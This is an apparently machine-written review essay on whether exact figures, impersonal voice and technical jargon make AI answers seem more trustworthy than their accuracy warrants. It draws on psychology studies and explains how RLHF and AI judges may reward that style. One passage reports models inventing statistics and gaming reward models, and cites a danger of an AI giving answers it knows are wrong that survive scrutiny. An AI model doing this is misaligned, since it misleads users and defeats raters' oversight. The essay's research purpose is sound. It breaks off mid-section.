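# Impersonal, number-heavy style and unearned trust in human judgements of AI answers

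## The style in question and what makes trust in it unearned

Impersonal numeric style uses many figures, specific claims and technical words, and avoids "I", emotion and visible opinion. It appears in scientific abstracts, company reports and many answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who read or rate those answers often cannot check them, so they may judge partly by how an answer sounds. One question is whether the style increases trust in an answer regardless of its accuracy. Another is whether models that learn from human approval pick up the style for that reason.

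Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a lid helps when boiling water. One answer might be: "Yes, I think so. You'll probably use about a quarter less gas, and a litre should boil roughly two minutes sooner, because less heat gets away as steam." Another might be: "Yes. A lid reduces gas consumption by 25% and shortens time to boiling by 120 seconds for 1 litre of water, owing to lower evaporative heat loss." The figures are invented. Both answers make the same claims about gas, time and steam, and a reader who hasn't measured any of these has no more reason to believe the second than the first.

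### The ingredients of the style

The second answer replaces loose quantities with exact figures and becomes impersonal by dropping "I" and "you". It uses technical terms, such as "evaporative heat loss" for heat that escapes as steam. It also removes the hedges "I think", "probably", "about", "should" and "roughly". This raises its assertiveness, which is how confidently an answer is worded, regardless of its accuracy.

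Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims in a text. A writer can raise it only by adding claims, so it is the same in any two answers with identical content, and comparing them cannot test its effect. Experiments on persuasion do, however, link it to how far people change their minds. Claim density is also different from the number of figures in a text. For example, "Paris is the capital of France and lies on the Seine" makes two checkable claims but contains no figures.

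The lid answers arguably don't quite agree in content either, because "about a quarter" is still true if the saving is 23%, while "25%" may not be. Exactness is therefore never purely a matter of style. For an experiment, though, it is enough that both versions are true or both are false.

To find out which feature of style sways readers, an experimenter needs pairs of answers that differ in one feature but agree in content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs with a language model in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions carried the marks of machine rewriting. In their example of jargon, a plain remark that exercise helps with blood pressure and body weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Isolating a single feature is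 difficult, however. Their example of wordiness also adds a figure (30 minutes a day) and a hormone (cortisol), so a reader who preferred it might be responding to either of those.

Language models lean towards parts of the style. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Essays written mostly by the chatbot had about half as many pronouns as essays by people without one, and 14% more nouns. They also relied more often on statistics and expert opinion, according to the language model that sorted the arguments. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also describes heavy use of nouns, and *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that every model it compared with human writers used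 longer words, in every kind of text.

But AI text does not always have every feature of this style. When Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise student essays on self-driving cars, pronouns fell by 40 to 60%, but both positive and negative emotional words became more common. In scientific prose, dates are more typical of human authors, and models often remove them when revising, according to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026). "AI style" is therefore a poor synonym for impersonal numeric style. Both use few pronouns and many nouns, but it is less certain that AI style relies on figures, and it hardly lacks emotion.

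### Unearned trust, on true answers and on false ones

Unearned trust is the rise in belief or approval that a style causes when the content and its accuracy stay the same. Its size is the share of readers who accept the styled version minus the share who accept the plain one. If 70% accept the second lid answer and 55% accept the first (invented numbers again), the style has produced 15 percentage points of unearned trust.

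A single comparison can't show whether the added trust is unearned, because the answer may be true. If the lid does save a quarter of the gas, the extra 15 readers in every hundred who accept the claim are right, and the style seems to have helped them. The experimenter has to repeat the comparison with false answers. If the style raises acceptance of those too, it has simply made readers more willing to say yes, which is bias. If it raises acceptance of true answers but not false ones, readers have become better at telling the two apart, perhaps because an exact figure gave them something to compare with what they already knew.

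Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, kept the two counts separate. They showed high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with a model's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. They paid participants a 25-cent bonus for each answer they judged correctly. They varied the explanation that came with the answer but did not test numeric style.

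| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer with arguments in its favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer with the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Only the two-sided explanation moved both columns in the right direction. The paper calls the one-sided explanations and the reasoning "persuasive but not informative", which is harsher than its results justify, because the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. With 25 people in each condition, each percentage rests on about 100 verdicts, so a four-point change, such as the rise from 54.2% to 58.0%, could easily be chance. Still, overall acceptance alone would not have shown the difference between these patterns.

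Psychologists have a more general tool for the same job, signal detection theory, which measures discrimination and response bias separately. The measure of discrimination, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Response bias is the overall tendency to give one verdict rather than the other. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) used the method to test whether people could tell a lawyer's advice from a model's, and notes that average ratings cannot separate discrimination from bias.

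The distinction matters in practice because it is easy to shift bias and hard to improve discrimination. *Beyond Belief* (2026) used language models as judges of misinformation. Three kinds of message, one of them unrelated to the task, made one model markedly more sceptical of true and false items alike, while its AUC changed by less than 0.005.

### When a figure is worth trusting

It can be reasonable to trust figures. If a local reporter writes that a bridge carries 41,300 vehicles a day, somebody has probably counted, and the reporter has probably spent time finding the count. A reporter who invents a figure risks their reputation. Signalling theory, a branch of economics that *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies to written messages, holds that a signal is more credible the more time, effort or reputational risk it requires of its sender. A language model can produce a figure without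 that effort or risk. It can write "41,300" as easily as "a lot", whether or not anyone has counted, and training on human approval has produced a model that made up statistics.

An example with invented numbers shows how the broken link affects a reader's reasoning. Of 100 reports by human writers, 50 are accurate and 50 are inaccurate. Exact figures appear in 60% of the accurate reports and 30% of the inaccurate ones. That makes 30 accurate reports with figures and 15 inaccurate ones, so a reader who sees exact figures is right to raise the chance of accuracy from 50% to 30 in 45, or 67%.

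If a model writes 100 reports, again half of them accurate, and puts exact figures in 60% of both kinds, there will be 30 accurate reports with figures and 30 inaccurate ones. A report with figures then has a 50% chance of being accurate, the same as before the reader saw the figures. A reader who carries over the old habit will still put the chance at 67%, and the extra 17 percentage points of trust are unearned.

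The same habit makes the reader trust plain answers too little. Among the human reports without figures, 20 are accurate and 35 are not, so the reader has learned to give such reports a 36% chance of being accurate. A plain answer from the model has a 50% chance, so the reader underrates it by 14 points. The reader now rates a styled answer about 30 points higher than a plain one, though both are equally likely to be accurate.

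The cue's value depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on how common figures are. The odds that a text is accurate after seeing a cue equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more often the cue appears in accurate texts than in inaccurate ones. That multiplier is 2 for the human reports and 1 for the model's. It would also be 1 for a model that put figures in 95% of its answers, whether accurate or not. If a model instead used figures in 60% of its accurate answers and 50% of its inaccurate ones, the cue would have a little value and the right answer would be 55%. The size of the surplus therefore depends on how often each model uses figures in accurate and inaccurate answers, which its readers rarely know.

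In theory, readers should adjust. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) models a professor who can write a weak recommendation letter for free or a strong one at a cost of 4. In equilibrium, the employer takes a strong letter into account two times in three. When AI cuts the cost to 1, that falls to one time in six, and even the professor ends up worse off because they cannot promise not to use the tool.

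*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines applications on an online job platform. Before AI writing tools, applicants who put in more effort sent applications with stronger signals, but among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, more effort went with weaker signals. The paper offers this as a reason why employers may have stopped valuing the signals. Readers of ordinary messages seem not to have fully adjusted, since *Blissful (A)Ignorance* finds that people still form overly positive impressions of writers even though generative AI is widely used.

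### How ratings become training

A misjudgement by a rater, a person paid or asked to score or compare model answers, has wider effects than one by an ordinary reader, because developers use ratings to train the model. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, or that another model predicts they will prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the basic recipe, which begins with a model that can already answer questions.

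First, raters compare two or more answers to each question in a large and varied set, and mark which they prefer.

The second step is to train a reward model on these choices. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts the model until the gaps between scores match the raters' choices. Under the usual formula, which Bharadwaj and colleagues also use, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance. Suppose raters compare the answers in 100 pairs like the two lid answers and choose the styled version 60 times. A reward model that fits those choices will score the styled version about 0.4 higher, even if the two answers in each pair were equally accurate.

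In the third step, the language model answers a fresh batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many times. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert says the results of optimizing too hard for the reward model's scores include verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful.

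Accuracy affects this loop only as far as raters can detect it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as systems become more capable than their supervisors. One danger they describe is an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, but that hold up to human scrutiny. Unearned trust can also arise without deception, when raters cannot tell which answer is accurate and style decides their choice.

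RLHF is now only one part of training. Developers also train models on mathematics and code problems where a program can check the result, and a persuasive style does not help an answer pass that check. But human comparison is still in use. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the work it pays crowd workers to do.

AI judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare answers, now do much of the comparing that people used to do, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more and one from a strong model at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, his book describes human preferences as noisy but low in bias and AI preferences as consistent but high in bias, so a judge's quirks show up systematically in the model it trains.

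The wording of the prompt may add to this. Lambert reprints an influential prompt from the chat test MT-Bench that lists "level of detail" among the things to weigh, along with accuracy and helpfulness. It includes a warning against favouring long answers but none against favouring unchecked details.

The bias most relevant to numeric style is concreteness bias, which *OffsetBias* (2024) defines as a judge's tendency to give more credibility to answers with specific details, such as numerical values, cited authorities and complex terms. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), the bias is harmful because judges neglect whether those details are correct, which encourages models to invent them. The definition covers several kinds of detail, so a judge could show the bias by favouring citations while being indifferent to figures. Length is a further complication, because adding detail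 makes an answer longer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists concreteness separately from length and, when testing for concreteness, excludes pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one. This limits the influence of length but does not remove it.

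## How exact figures change what readers believe

An exact figure gives listeners a quantity and a hint about how much the speaker knows. The usual explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate. He listed four maxims: be relevant, be clear, say as much as the listener needs but no more, and say only what you know to be true. Speakers often break these maxims, but listeners still interpret remarks as though the speaker were trying to follow them.

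Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, apply this to quantities with the example of a friend driving over from another city. If she says she will arrive in two hours and takes two and a half, nobody feels misled. If she says "115 minutes" and still hasn't appeared half an hour after that, you may wonder what has happened to her. The reasoning is roughly that a cooperative speaker gives no more detail than she can support. Your friend chose to count in minutes when she could have said "two hours", so she must have some basis for the minutes, and the true time is probably close to her figure.

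The listener can follow these steps without knowing anything about the roads. Someone who can't check a claim, such as a rater reading an AI answer on an unfamiliar subject, can still draw the inference. But the inference is sound only if the speaker gives no more detail than they know.

### One length of time in different units

Zhang and Schwarz asked 267 people on the University of Michigan campus to imagine that their car needed complicated repairs. The dealer expected the work to take "1 month", "30 days" or "31 days", depending on the group. Participants then gave the shortest and longest time they might have to wait. The gap averaged 24.8 days for "1 month" and just over 20 days for either of the other wordings. In a similar experiment, 90 students marked the earliest and latest likely completion dates of a construction project on a calendar. The dates were 140 days apart for an announced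 duration of "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

The range narrowed mostly on the late side. Students who read "1 year" allowed for the project to finish 97 days late, compared with 52 days for those who read "52 weeks". The allowance for finishing early shrank much less, from 43 days to 32. People know that projects tend to overrun, and the finer unit led them to expect this one to overrun less.

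The unit also affected people's choices. Another 84 people imagined renting a GPS device for a difficult 90-minute hike. They could choose a cheaper device with a battery life of up to two hours or a more expensive one with up to three. When the descriptions used hours, 26% chose the cheaper device. When they used minutes ("up to 120 minutes"), 57% did. Estimates from a separate group of 36 help explain the difference. They had guessed that the cheaper device's battery would really last 89 minutes, just too short for the hike, if the description said "2 hours", and 106 minutes if it said "120 minutes".

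In the building project, the larger number (52) made people expect a shorter delay than the smaller one (1), so the effect there can't come from larger numbers looking like more. That explanation could still account for the battery result, since 120 looks like more than 2.

These experiments changed only the unit, not the quantity, so they come close to matched pairs. But the repairs, buildings and batteries were imaginary, so the results can't show whether finer units make people worse at telling true claims from false ones.

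### When doubts about the speaker remove the effect

If readers are reasoning about the speaker, the effect should disappear once they doubt that the speaker knows or cares about the truth. Zhang and Schwarz tested this with 128 online participants, who read that a carmaker would release a new model in "2 years" or in "104 weeks". Half were told that the news came from the company's chief research officer, who had a reputation for good planning. They estimated that any delay would last 17.6 months on average after reading "2 years", but 9.6 months after "104 weeks". The other half were told that the news was a rumour from a fan website, and their average estimates, 17.4 and 13.8 months, did not differ reliably.

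The evidence that the source made the difference is weaker than these averages suggest. For the length of the delay, the contrast between officer and rumour was only marginally significant (p = .08). The contrast was clearer when participants rated the chance of an on-time launch, although the officer's "104 weeks" was rated only 0.7 points higher than his "2 years" (4.0 versus 3.3 on a seven-point scale).

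A third test varied the company's honesty. Sixty-five people imagined a power cut that their electricity company promised to end within "4 days" or "96 hours". Some were told that the company had spent 11 years on a list of the most trustworthy firms, and others that it had repeatedly falsified its financial reports. The unit made no difference when the company was dishonest. When it was trustworthy, people given "4 days" estimated a 43% chance that power would return early and a 26% chance that it would return on the last day, while those given "96 hours" estimated 17% and 49%.

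Adding each pair gives 69% for "4 days" and 66% for "96 hours", so the exact wording hardly affected confidence that the company would keep its promise. It did make people think the power would return close to the stated time, which in this case was bad news. Exactness therefore makes a figure seem closer to the truth, but whether it also makes the speaker or the product look better depends on what the figure is about.

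For AI answers, the studies suggest that exact figures will sway readers who already believe the model is knowledgeable and honest, but have little effect on others. However, participants in these experiments learned outright that the source was a rumour or a cheat, whereas a chatbot's made-up figure comes with no such warning. Zhang and Schwarz acknowledge that they don't know how readily people notice such problems with a source in ordinary life.

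### A price from a person and a price from a program

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, compared a human source with a computer program. They told 112 online participants that a DVD drive sold for either $30 or $29.75 and asked what the retailer had paid for it. People answer such questions by starting from the number they are given, the "anchor", and adjusting away from it. When the price came from the retailer, participants estimated that the retailer had paid $8.20 less than the round price but only $4.70 less than the exact one, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large.

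The other half picked three online shops and watched a program apparently fetch the prices and average them. Their adjustments were $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the exact one, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations and well within chance. The proposed explanation is that a program does not choose $29.75 over $30 in order to tell anyone anything, so the extra digits don't communicate anything.

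This experiment leaves open how readers treat figures from a language model. It suggests, reassuringly, that readers who think of a chatbot as a calculator will read nothing into its decimal places. But the program in the experiment calculated an average, and averages come out in odd cents whoever works them out, so participants might have ignored the digits even if a shop assistant had done the sum. A chatbot also behaves much more like Grice's speaker than a price-averaging script does: it replies to a question, selects what to mention, and may write "about a quarter" in one sentence and "25%" in the next. Readers who see a choice there may draw the usual conclusion from it. The experiment also measured how strongly a price influenced a guess about something else, not whether people believed the price. It had only about 28 people per condition, and they had no conversation with the program.

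An exact figure also has to be relevant to the question to affect people's estimates. In another of the Zhang and Schwarz experiments, 95 participants learned that the basketball player LeBron James, ranked fifth in the league for shooting, had made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. Those who saw 50.2% guessed 47.3% for the player in eighth place, while those who saw 50% guessed 41.0%. When the question was about the player in 108th place, the decimal made no reliable difference. People seem to use fine distinctions only when they are comparing things that are close together.

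Readers may also take the same figure more or less literally depending on who they think is speaking. *Imprecise personae*, a study of how people interpret descriptions such as "the price is $200", finds that they read "nerdy" speakers as more exact than "chill" ones. A dry, technical voice might have a similar effect, but the experiment varied the speaker's persona, not the writing style. Conversely, Beltrama, Solt and Burnett report in *Context, precision, and social perception* that people rate a speaker's status and solidarity differently depending on whether the speaker says "forty-nine minutes" or "about fifty minutes".

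### Whose advice people take

Exact figures can also make their source seem more confident. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published two experiments on this in 2014. In the first, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions and estimated how confident each answerer had been. They attributed more confidence to people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" than to those who gave answers like "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 paid participants guessed prices in a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. Audience members suggested prices, some round ($60) and some exact ($63). When the players chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had suggested exact prices.

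One task measured how sure a source seemed, but a reader can easily think that somebody is confident and wrong. The game comes nearer to measuring trust, since the players had to pick an adviser and use the advice. Based on the game, the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that a charlatan could use false precision to look like an expert. Oppenheimer pointed out that this is risky because a more specific claim is easier to get wrong. Some research on legal settings suggests that people distrust a confident speaker after a mistake, though this deters a source only if somebody finds the mistake.

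People will sometimes prefer a narrow estimate even when they know it is wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had participants rank estimates in three studies. For one question, participants learned that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and compared two guesses, "140–150" and "50–300". Only the wide range contains 159, yet 90% of participants thought the narrow one was better.

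This preference is more reasonable than it sounds, because the narrow guess was slightly closer to the truth as well as far more useful. The middle of the narrow range, 145, is 14 countries away from the true number, while the middle of the wide range, 175, is 16 away. In another example from the same work, which Zhang and Schwarz cite, the middle of the preferred range was also closer. When the true value was $22.5 billion, 80% preferred "$18–20 billion", whose middle is $3.5 billion out, to "$20–40 billion", whose middle is $7.5 billion out.

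Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, explain such preferences as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure accuracy by dividing the error by the width of the range:

normalized error = (t − m) / g

Here t is the true value, m the middle of the range and g its width. Someone who guesses "120–140" for the number of UN members is off by 29 with a width of 20, which gives a normalized error of about 1.5. Someone who guesses "130–132" is off by 28 with a width of 2, which gives 14. The two errors are almost the same size, but the more precise guess scores far worse. The model balances this penalty with a credit for narrowness, because a narrow range is more informative.

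A reader who doesn't know t can apply only half of this rule, because they can see the width of a range at once but may never learn its error. Yaniv and Foster make a similar point about forecasters, who get credit for being informative as soon as they speak and for being accurate only later, if at all. Similarly, a rater who scores an AI answer and moves on to the next never learns whether the answer was accurate.

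Still, a narrow human estimate is usually a sign of a small error. In the 1997 experiments, 131 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions by one of three methods. Within each person's answers, narrower ranges tended to have smaller errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. But a reader who assumes that the truth lies inside the range will often be wrong. When participants aimed for ranges that would contain the right answer 95% of the time, only 43% did, and the typical participant would have had to make every range 17 times wider to reach the target.

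Precision is a less reliable sign of knowledge when the speaker knows little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave more precise answers than their own confidence supported, even though they were free to be as vague as they liked. A range wide enough to make them confident would have been too vague to be worth giving. Being allowed to answer "don't know" let them avoid this conflict. Mandelkern and a co-author argue that such narrow guesses are a reasonable way to balance being right against being informative, rather than the overconfidence they are usually taken to show. Either way, listeners who assume that detail reflects knowledge will trust these answers too much, and a chatbot that seldom admits ignorance encourages the same mistake.

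### Where exact figures do not help

Exact figures are harder to remember and to calculate with than round ones. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) gave 1,047 people three short news extracts containing either exact numbers or the same numbers rounded to one leading digit. One extract said the University of California had offered places to 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants; the rounded version said 30,000 of 40,000. Participants were then asked to recall the numbers. Answers within 10% of the exact value counted as correct, even for people who had seen only the rounded one. The rounded group still did better, with 68% of answers correct against 49%.

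The gap widened when participants had to work something out, such as the percentage of applicants who got a place. Of those who had read round numbers, 60% came within 10% of the right answer, compared with 27% of those who had read exact numbers. The experiment didn't measure trust, but rough arithmetic is one of the few checks a reader without specialist knowledge can make, and exact figures may make that check less likely to succeed. An answer full of exact figures could be more convincing while its errors are harder to spot.

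Readers don't always want so much detail, either. In a survey by Nguyen and colleagues, 72 people judged how far a newspaper should round various numbers. About 80% were content with two or three leading digits, so that 5,252,454 miles became "5.25 million" or "5.3 million". They wanted more digits when a number appeared in full, without the word "million". Writers may worry more about rounding than readers do. Nguyen and colleagues recount that when surveyors measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet, they reported 29,002 so that nobody would suspect them of rounding.

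Non-round figures can even lower people's opinion of the thing they describe. In *Revisiting attribute framing*, Jain, Gaeth and colleagues (2020) studied how people respond to the same property presented in a good or a bad light, such as meat labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". They found that a non-round number draws more attention to the value and prompts readers to compare it with an ideal, which strengthens the framing effect. According to the university's press release, *Consumers prefer round numbers even when the specific number is better news* (2020), people are likely to think less of a vaccine if they hear that it is 91.27% effective than if they hear that it is 90% effective. Presumably the non-round figure makes them think of 100%.

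This result is compatible with what Jerez-Fernandez and her colleagues found, although it looks like the opposite. Jain and colleagues measured opinions of the product, while the price game measured opinions of the adviser. A reader may believe every digit of "91.27%", think that its author knows the subject well, and still be disappointed in the vaccine. Rating an AI answer is more like judging the adviser, though a rater who wanted good news might let disappointment affect the score.

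Using a number instead of a word is different from using an exact number. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked 258 people to imagine a financial adviser who called a stock "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave it "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance." Participants then learned what had happened and rated the adviser's credibility. Collins and Mandel repeated the experiment with 601 people, using 25% and 75%.

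When advisers gave a low probability and the stock rose anyway, those who had used a number were more credible than those who had used a word, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When the stock did not rise, those who had used a word were more credible, by 0.80 and 0.46. The format made no difference for high probabilities. Collins and Mandel attribute this pattern to the advice each phrase implies. "Unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, so the adviser looks wise or foolish depending on the result, while "a 20% chance" leaves the recommendation unclear. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both sound like a reason to buy.

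Participants on average took "unlikely" to mean a 48% chance, so the word and the number did not mean quite the same thing to them. The experiments therefore did not hold content fixed, as a test of style requires. Collins and Mandel also mention earlier experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, in which the format had no significant effect on credibility before participants knew the outcome. People reading an AI answer usually don't know the outcome yet either. This research therefore does not support the idea that any number is more credible than any word.

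Most of the positive results for exact figures come from studies of prices, delivery times and quiz answers, where readers have little reason to suspect the source. Readers may not respond the same way to economic forecasts or political targets.

### Graphs and formulas

If figures lend credibility, other signs of science might too. The best-known evidence comes from *Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014). According to *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* (Preston, 2014), 61 people read about an invented drug that cut the chance of catching a cold from 87% to 47%, and half of them also saw a plain bar graph of those two numbers. Of those who read only the text, 68% said the drug really reduced illness, compared with 97% of those who also saw the graph. With about 30 people in each group, the gap is eight or nine people.

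In a second experiment, the text-only group read the numbers twice, to rule out repetition as the cause, and the version with the graph was still more persuasive. Both groups remembered the numbers equally well. A third experiment replaced the graph with a chemical formula, C21H29FO5, in the description of another invented drug. People who saw the formula expected the drug to work for almost six hours, compared with a little under four for those who didn't. The description mistakenly said the drug contained helium, but the H in the formula stands for hydrogen.

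These results call for more caution than their fame suggests. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) ran four replications of the graph experiment on two crowdsourcing platforms, with 623 people in all. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. They also tested whether the chart in the original experiment may have persuaded people by helping them understand how well the drug works, which would not be unearned trust. Charts did seem to improve understanding, though probably by very little.

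Journals have also retracted or corrected many of Wansink's papers because of problems with the data, as Preston notes in a 2018 update. The replications dealt with charts, so they don't directly contradict the result for the chemical formula. But that result comes from the same paper and has no independent support here, so it is a poor basis for claims about formulas in AI answers. The evidence on exact quantities is stronger because it comes from several research groups.

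## Impersonal voice, technical words and ease of reading

Technical words can make an answer look expert, but they also make it harder to read. Psychologists' accounts of these two effects make opposite predictions about trust. On the fluency account, text that is easy to read feels true, so readers should trust dense technical prose less. On the authority account, readers believe text that looks expert, so they should trust the same prose more. Impersonal voice doesn't raise this conflict, because changing "I think a lid helps" to "a lid helps" doesn't make the sentence harder to read.

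### Two responses to difficult prose

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. The fluency account assumes that readers notice this ease without knowing its cause. True statements are often familiar, and familiar statements are easy to read, so ease is a reasonable sign of truth. But a legible font or a common word also makes a sentence easy to read, and a reader who overlooks this may take the ease as evidence that the claim is true.

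Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, lists reasons why difficult writing might impress readers. People with large vocabularies tend to do better on intelligence tests, so long words may suggest a clever author. Under Grice's maxims, readers expect a cooperative writer to be as clear as the subject allows, so they may conclude that a hard text contains hard ideas. Readers who have struggled through a page may also want to believe that it was worth the effort. Many writers count on such reactions. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent.

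Bromme, Scharrer and Stadtler (2015) point out in *Is It Believable When It's Scientific?* that readers can also draw conclusions about a text's integrity, and so about its validity, from whether it follows the conventions of science. As with exact figures, this inference is less safe when the writer is a language model.

Readers who find a text difficult should trust it less if they blame the writer, but may trust it more if they blame the subject. Experts have little difficulty because they know the terms, and they can check the claims anyway. Newcomers struggle more but can't tell whether simpler words would have done. A reader in a hurry may see that a passage looks technical and take this as a sign of expertise without trying to follow it. Someone who has to act on the answer can't skip the hard parts so easily. Technical wording should therefore raise trust among hurried newcomers to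 a subject they expect to be hard, and lower it among people who need to understand the text and think they ought to be able to.

### Needlessly long words and easy sentences

Oppenheimer gave each of 71 students an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate study in English. For the most complex version of each excerpt, he had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and for a middle version, one in three. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, and he combined the two into a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the middle versions −0.17 and the most complex ones −2.1. The correlation between complexity and score shrank from −0.24 to −0.14 once he controlled for how hard the students found the text, as the fluency account predicts.

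Replacing words mechanically may simply have produced bad prose, so Oppenheimer also used two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Thirty-nine students each read one and rated the author's intelligence on a seven-point scale. Ratings were 0.9 points higher for the simpler translation when students knew that Descartes was the author and 0.7 points higher when they didn't. Knowing that he was the author raised ratings about twice as much as the simpler translation did.

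In a third experiment, 85 students read either a sociology abstract full of long words or a version with shorter synonyms. The shorter words raised the author's score from 4.26 to 4.80, although they also came from a thesaurus.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Oppenheimer reports all three differences as significant at the 5% level, but on the usual tests his statistics correspond to p-values of about .09, .06 and .05, though all three differences are in the same direction. The first and third experiments also tested ornate rather than technical vocabulary. The longest synonym in a thesaurus adds no information, whereas "evaporative" in "evaporative heat loss" specifies how the heat escapes. Finally, the students judged applicants and authors, not whether a claim was true.

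People agree more readily with "A is more than B" than with "B is less than A", though the two mean the same. Skylark (2021), in *More is easier?*, calls this the "more-credible" effect and studied it in nine experiments with 5,643 people. In earlier research that he describes, participants judged 42% of comparisons between men and women to be true when they were worded with "more", and 30% when they were worded with "less". Skylark found the same pattern for claims about the environment, such as "Deforestation is a more serious problem than plastic waste", but not for every set of statements he tested.

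When the effect appeared, people read the "more" sentences faster, and the difference in speed accounted for part of the effect. In a set of statements where the wording did not affect judgements of truth, it did not meaningfully affect reading time either. Both findings fit the fluency account, though other causes probably contribute too. In two of the experiments, with 1,049 people in total, Skylark warned some participants not to judge truth by how easy the sentences were to read. The warning had no meaningful effect, although an earlier experiment with about 40 people per group had suggested that such a warning might help.

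Skylark's pairs hold content fixed better than Oppenheimer's do, because the two sentences in each pair are logically equivalent. But the sentences are short and plain, so they show that ease can affect belief, but not how much trust a paragraph of technical terms would lose.

### Formal, scientific and technical wording

Nath (2007), in *Expectation States*, found some support for the authority account. When 139 students rated individual words, they thought formal words were more likely than informal synonyms to make a stranger seem competent. Another 247 students rated messages in which someone explained a choice to a partner in a joint task. Each message had a formal and an informal version. The formal version made the sender seem more competent in four of the six pairs, made no reliable difference in one, and made the sender seem less competent, by 1.4 points, in the other.

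The students rated the formal message in the reversed pair as *less* formal than its informal twin, although Nath suggests that it was awkward or too formal. In all six pairs, the message rated more formal on average was also rated more competent, though in one pair the differences could have been due to chance. Messages that sound formal may therefore also seem competent, but choosing words from a list doesn't guarantee that a message will sound formal.

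These results are compatible with Oppenheimer's. Nath's formal words included "incorrect", "selected" and "rectangle", which are easy for students to read, whereas Oppenheimer's substitutions made the text measurably harder. Formal words may raise trust until they become hard to read, and then lower it. This is a conjecture, because neither researcher varied formality and difficulty separately.

A text can look scientific without being believed. Thomm and Bromme (2012), in *It should at least seem scientific!*, studied which features make a text seem scientific to laypeople and whether that impression contributes to its credibility. They also separated laypeople's own judgements from those laypeople would expect experts to make. Raters of AI answers may similarly give a technical answer a high score because they assume an expert would approve, without being convinced themselves.

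In *The illusion of credibility*, Hämmerli, Beisbart and colleagues identified the features that make social media posts look scientific and then varied them. They report that pseudoscientific posts benefited from these features, although their content did not deserve it. But they mainly tested whether people saw the posts as scientific, which is weaker than believing them.

Jargon can also put readers off. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) describes tests of how to explain "trusted execution environments", a technology for keeping data secure while a computer processes it. One participant asked for more detail without "complicated verbiage", and the paper advises against jargon. The word "trusted" itself made some participants warier. They were thinking about the safety of their own information, so they had a reason to want to understand. The fluency account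 should hold in that situation, although a few comments aren't enough to establish how common the reaction was.

### "It is certain" and "I am certain"

Claims of certainty can backfire in the same way as the word "trusted". *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies, with 2,784 people, that compared plain statements with ones the speaker called certain, either impersonally ("it is certain") or personally ("I am certain").

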